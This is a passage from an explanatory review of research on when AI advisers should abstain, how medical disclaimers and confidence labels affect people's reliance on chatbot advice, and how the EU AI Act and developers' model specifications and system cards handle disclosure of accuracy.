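Abstention stopped the AI's errors from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did alone. Some probably took the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The conditions it did mention may also have drawn their attention away from the others.

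The rise in missed treatments was about the same for physicians (11 points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points), who have less training. The rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. If the difference by prior use is real, people may need to learn what it means when an AI gives no advice, whatever their medical expertise.

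*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that what people learned about an AI's decision to defer significantly affected their accuracy in a wildlife conservation task. Even a system that always abstained at the right times would therefore need to explain its abstentions well.

### Abstaining when the user is likely to do better alone

An AI adviser can also use the user's own answer to decide whether to give advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online workers each estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. An algorithm estimated the same risks. Based on each worker's first estimate, a second model trained on earlier participants' answers showed the algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate than the worker's.

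| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Share of differing estimates they adopted | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 31% | 0.770 |
| At random | 68% | 0.755 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 74% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 72% | 0.825 |

The score is 1 minus the average squared error. Withholding estimates at random more than doubled acceptance but did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from withholding the right ones. The last row assumes knowledge that no real system has, but it shows how much could be gained from better timing.

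Noti and Chen call the stronger response to rarer advice a scarcity effect. Wolczynski and colleagues found no average effect on acceptance, perhaps because they withheld advice less often (on two of eight decisions, compared with 63% of cases for Noti and Chen's second model). Noti and Chen did not compare people by perceived expertise, so some of their participants may have reacted in the opposite way.

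Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, take this approach further, with an adviser fitted to one expert's strengths and habits. Their starting point is that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person's own view, and that resolving a contradiction takes time. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version of their reasoning gives the value of speaking up as

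chance that the user accepts × (chance that the AI is right − chance that the user is right) × value of a right answer − cost of the user's time

where both chances of being right apply to cases in which the two disagree. In the example of the load-bearing walls, where the chatbot is right in about 86% of its disagreements with the homeowner and 32% of those with the builder, the middle term is 0.72 for the homeowner and −0.36 for the builder. Unless the chatbot knows something about the particular wall, it should speak up to the homeowner and leave the builder alone.

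*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates a longer-term drawback of redundant advice. Each redundant piece reduces the chance that the user will follow the next one by 30%, so three in a row lower it from 100% to 34%. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it again. With simulated users who were always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, well-timed advice produced 86.6% correct decisions on average, compared with 83.6% for constant advice and 65.1% for none. When users were right on only 80% of familiar tasks, constant advice worked best. The simulation assumes that redundant advice makes people less likely to follow later advice, so it can't be evidence for that effect, but the experts' falling acceptance in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for it.

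### One product for both groups

A company that tested abstention on users like Wolczynski and colleagues' participants and measured only average acceptance would have seen no effect. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately by perceived expertise. They also suggest asking new users a few questions about their expertise, then giving confident users an adviser that sometimes abstains and everyone else one that always gives advice.

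Self-ratings are a poor basis for deciding which advice to withhold, though. The self-rated experts were only slightly more accurate than everyone else, and a small study in *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy at guessing strangers' incomes. The same paper describes a better method that uses a person's earlier answers to estimate how likely they are to be right on similar cases. In a test with 30 people, when either the person or the AI was right but not both, this method identified which one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that used only the AI's confidence. It needs 20 answers from each user and a task with known outcomes, so it would suit a hospital or bank better than a general chatbot.

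Some design changes could help both experts and non-experts. A product that asks for the user's answer first can avoid recommending an alternative that is no better. The selective adviser in the finance experiment left out this kind of advice. When the product abstains, it can tell users whether it lacks an answer or has no reason to disagree, so that they don't mistake silence for a "no". It could also let users ask for the advice anyway, which would restore some of the support that non-experts lose.

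Confident beginners are the hardest users to serve because they need advice as much as any novice but may tire of it as quickly as an expert. If the adviser stayed silent on the questions they get wrong, their mistakes would go uncorrected. It would do better to drop minor suggestions and still offer important corrections.

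## Disclaimers, reliability labels and disclosure rules

An AI adviser that answers every question can still warn people about its limits. The simplest warning is a disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", which stays the same however likely the answer is to be right. Early chatbots often gave disclaimers with medical answers, but many recent models rarely do.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

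Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions). The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, submitting each prompt three times, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

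| Year of the models' release | Average share of answers to questions with a disclaimer | Highest share for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The averages make the decline look steadier than it was, since the 2022 figure comes from one model and another model still gave disclaimers in more than half of its answers in 2024. Rates also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

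Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, so a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, so disclaimers did become rarer, but Gemini still gave them often.

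Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't mention the model's own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and got very different results. They sent 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier tests, explicitly told the patient to see a professional in 89% of its answers. All four models gave stronger referrals when the symptoms were more urgent.

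A referral is usually more useful to a patient than a disclaimer, because most people already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor but may not know that a sudden headache needs medical attention the same day.

### Disclaimers in 2026

Flathers and colleagues' audit of mental health advice is the closest thing to an update. Across all 41 models, 11% of answers included a disclaimer and 85% recommended consulting a professional. The recommendation rate may be too high because a language model counted the recommendations. In a sample that people also checked, the model counted recommendations in 85% of answers, while the human reviewers counted them in 74%.

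Disclaimer rates varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations, although disclaimers became rarer in some families. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them in about 60% of its answers to patients and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%.

The difference between the 11% and Sharma and colleagues' 0.97% does not show that disclaimers are returning, because the two teams used different types of question. Both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on mental health, and it included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' search-style questions but only 12% of its answers to Flathers and colleagues' descriptions by patients. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but such a large gap suggests that the type of question matters a lot.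 Results for medical images also vary widely between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in 0% to 12% of its answers about mammograms, depending on the version.

Even when disclaimers are common, they may not appear where they are most needed. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no relationship between how often the answers to a case were harmful and how often they included disclaimers.

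### What a standing disclaimer does

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of discouraging people from accepting advice automatically. The 397 participants each answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that half was good and half was bad.

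One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with the words GPT-4o had given a low probability highlighted in colour. The last group saw GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer, so they had to work out its recommendation.

| | Advice alone | With disclaimer | With highlighting | Without the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic:** followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
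| **Logic:** rejected good advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| **Jars:** followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| **Jars:** rejected good advice | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |

These figures cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved their answer more than halfway to the advice.

On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced over-reliance. They also seemed to increase under-reliance, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer seemed to reduce both, and only the disclaimer significantly raised the rate of following good advice relative to that of following bad advice (from 1.17 to 1.62, *p* = .04). On the jar task, nothing significantly improved that ratio. Final answers were about equally accurate in all four groups on both tasks.

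The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is weak evidence that it works. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about two would probably have been significant by chance. If the reminder worked by making people check the advice, they should also have spent more time on it, but the disclaimer added the least time of the three changes. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

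The usefulness of these changes also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a better model is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and people respond to it as Bo and colleagues' participants did on the logic questions. People who see only its advice would make about 36 mistaken decisions about whether to follow it. With highlighting they would make 47, because rejecting good advice would be the more common mistake. With the disclaimer they would make about 31, if its effect is real.

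Disclaimers have had mixed effects in medicine. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the conversations included a disclaimer, but the disclaimers did not consistently make people more willing to seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimer wording, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

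### Why a warning needs to vary

Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Users would learn from this how much harm a mistake could do, but not how likely one is.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, the warning doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose instead that the warning appears on six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. Then 40% of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with about 5% of the others, and a user could find six of the ten mistakes by checking only the 15 answers with a warning.

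The warning must be accurate as well as selective. If it appeared on 15 of the 100 answers at random, about 10% of those 15 would be wrong, the same rate as among all 100, and users might stop checking the other 85. Even the accurate warning misses four mistakes, which users could be less likely to catch if they assume that an answer without a warning has been verified.

A standing disclaimer can still help people who overestimate the AI in general, but it would help more if it included an accuracy figure. In the load-bearing wall example, the chatbot is more accurate than the homeowner but less accurate than the builder, and neither can tell from "AI can make mistakes" whether to defer. If the disclaimer read "This chatbot judges about nine walls in ten correctly", the homeowner would have a reason to accept its answer and the builder would have a reason to keep their own, provided each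 had a fair idea of their own accuracy.

### Labels that vary by answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of labelling individual answers. Most of the team worked at Meta during the research. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

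Some answers had no label. Others showed high or low confidence in words, as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in a more prominent bubble. Still others had icons for sources, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

The labels made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence labels at 3.77 on average, and those with low-confidence labels at 3.62. Whether an answer was correct made a similarly small difference, with correct answers rated at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. So people usually thought wrong answers were fairly accurate, whatever the label. Once they learned the truth, the type of label no longer had a significant effect on their trust in the chatbot.

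These results don't show what happens when labels are reliable, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. But the effects of confidence and correctness seemed to add together, so as a rough estimate, right answers labelled "high" would have scored about 0.3 points above wrong answers labelled "low". That is twice the gap between right and wrong answers in the experiment, but still small.

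People might pay more attention to a label after seeing it many times and learning that it was accurate. They might also respond more strongly when they have to act on the answer. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people had to choose an answer, and low stated confidence led many of them to reject good advice.

Warren and colleagues suggest that labels may be safer if they understate confidence, because people's trust fell sharply when a confident answer proved wrong. The average drop was 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and 0.41 after a low one. Some of that difference probably arose because people who saw "high" started with more trust to lose. Understating confidence may also lead people to ignore a correct answer, which these ratings don't measure.

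People can misread even an accurate label. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about percentage labels. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are correct" would avoid most of these misreadings.

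### When disclosure backfires

The best-known evidence that disclosure can do harm comes from research on human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars up close, gave them written suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. Only some of the people whose advisers benefited from high estimates learned about this conflict of interest.

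Advisers suggested about $20 per jar on average when their conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than people who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the higher suggestions. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about biased advice once the other person has been warned.

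Neither reason applies directly to a chatbot with a fixed warning under its chat box, because the model normally generates the same answer with or without it. The company that makes the chatbot is a closer parallel, since managers who think a warning protects them from blame may put less effort into preventing errors. That is plausible, but the coin experiment isn't evidence about how companies behave.

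The other half of the finding, that people don't know how much to discount advice, applies much better. Judging the right discount may even be harder with a chatbot. Someone who knows that an adviser profits from high estimates can at least adjust downwards, whereas someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" learns neither the size nor the direction of the error. Bo and colleagues' participants moved less towards the advice about the jars when it came with a disclaimer, but they still followed bad advice about half the time.

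Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more honest. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was trying to be open. If that impression makes people trust the chatbot's other answers more, a label could reduce reliance on the labeled answer but increase reliance on the others. Warren and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this because each person saw only one answer.

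The parallel would be complete for a chatbot that recommends products its company earns money from. The company would have a conflict of interest and could change the recommendations after disclosing it.

### Who learns what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires different disclosures for different people. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, the organisations that use them in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services.

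| Who receives the information | What providers must give them | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers of high-risk systems (Article 13) | Instructions that include the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known limitations | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| People who oversee high-risk systems (Article 14) | The means to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
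| People who interact directly with an AI system (Article 50) | Notice that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* points out that the amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

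Article 13 comes closest to requiring the information a user needs to decide how much weight to give an AI's advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the accuracy deployers can expect, what could reduce it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. A hospital or bank could use these figures to compare the system with its own staff. However, the figures describe average performance, so users would still need another way to tell which answers to doubt.

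Under Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable the people who supervise the system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that also cause over-reliance.

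There is also little reason to think awareness alone is enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had confirmed that they knew what the AI's silence meant, but some seem to have misread it anyway. Someone who knows about automation bias still has to work out which of the AI's answers are wrong, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject or an independent source. The duty also addresses only over-reliance, and an overseer who worries about that may start to reject good advice.

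The public gets much less information. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces Article 50, which requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Someone who opens a chatbot app to ask about a headache already knows this. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The mark shows where a text came from and would be the same on a right or wrong diagnosis, although DLA Piper (2026) compares the requirement to making the machine "show its work".

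So the Act gives the most information about accuracy to organisations, which often have experts to check the AI's output, and the least to individuals, who often don't. Some of this difference is defensible. A hospital chooses one system for thousands of patients and can interpret technical test results, while most patients would ignore a page of them. But a patient could understand a single sentence about how often a chatbot gives the right advice on symptoms like theirs, and Article 50 doesn't require one.

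### Developers' specifications and system cards

AI companies also set rules for how models should express uncertainty. In the 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It asked models to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. On medical, legal and financial topics, it asked them to keep any disclaimer short and to suggest consulting a professional where appropriate.

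The ranking alone isn't enough to decide when a model should answer. That also requires specifying how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule does.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also lists unnecessary warnings and disclaimers among the behaviours that make a model less helpful. These aims are compatible because a hedge on a doubtful answer gives the user information that a routine disclaimer doesn't.

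Both companies' guidance may therefore explain why their newest models, in Flathers and colleagues' audit, rarely gave patients a disclaimer but nearly always recommended a professional. But guidance only describes how a company wants its models to behave, so testing is needed to show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Companies publish some of those tests in system cards, which are technical reports on new models. In its 2025 system card for o3, a model that is now outdated, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false information on 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. A ChatGPT user who switched to o3 because it was newer and better at reasoning would have had good reason to want that information. The chat window showed only the same general notice for both models, that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

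Similarly, people who use Claude Mythos 5.1 would have to read its system card to find out that it guesses more than its predecessor.

Developers often choose hard questions for such tests, so showing a 33% error rate from one of them in the chat window could make users too suspicious of answers to ordinary questions. A company would instead need to measure accuracy on the kinds of questions its users actually ask, separately for topics such as medicine and home repairs, and update the figures with each new model.
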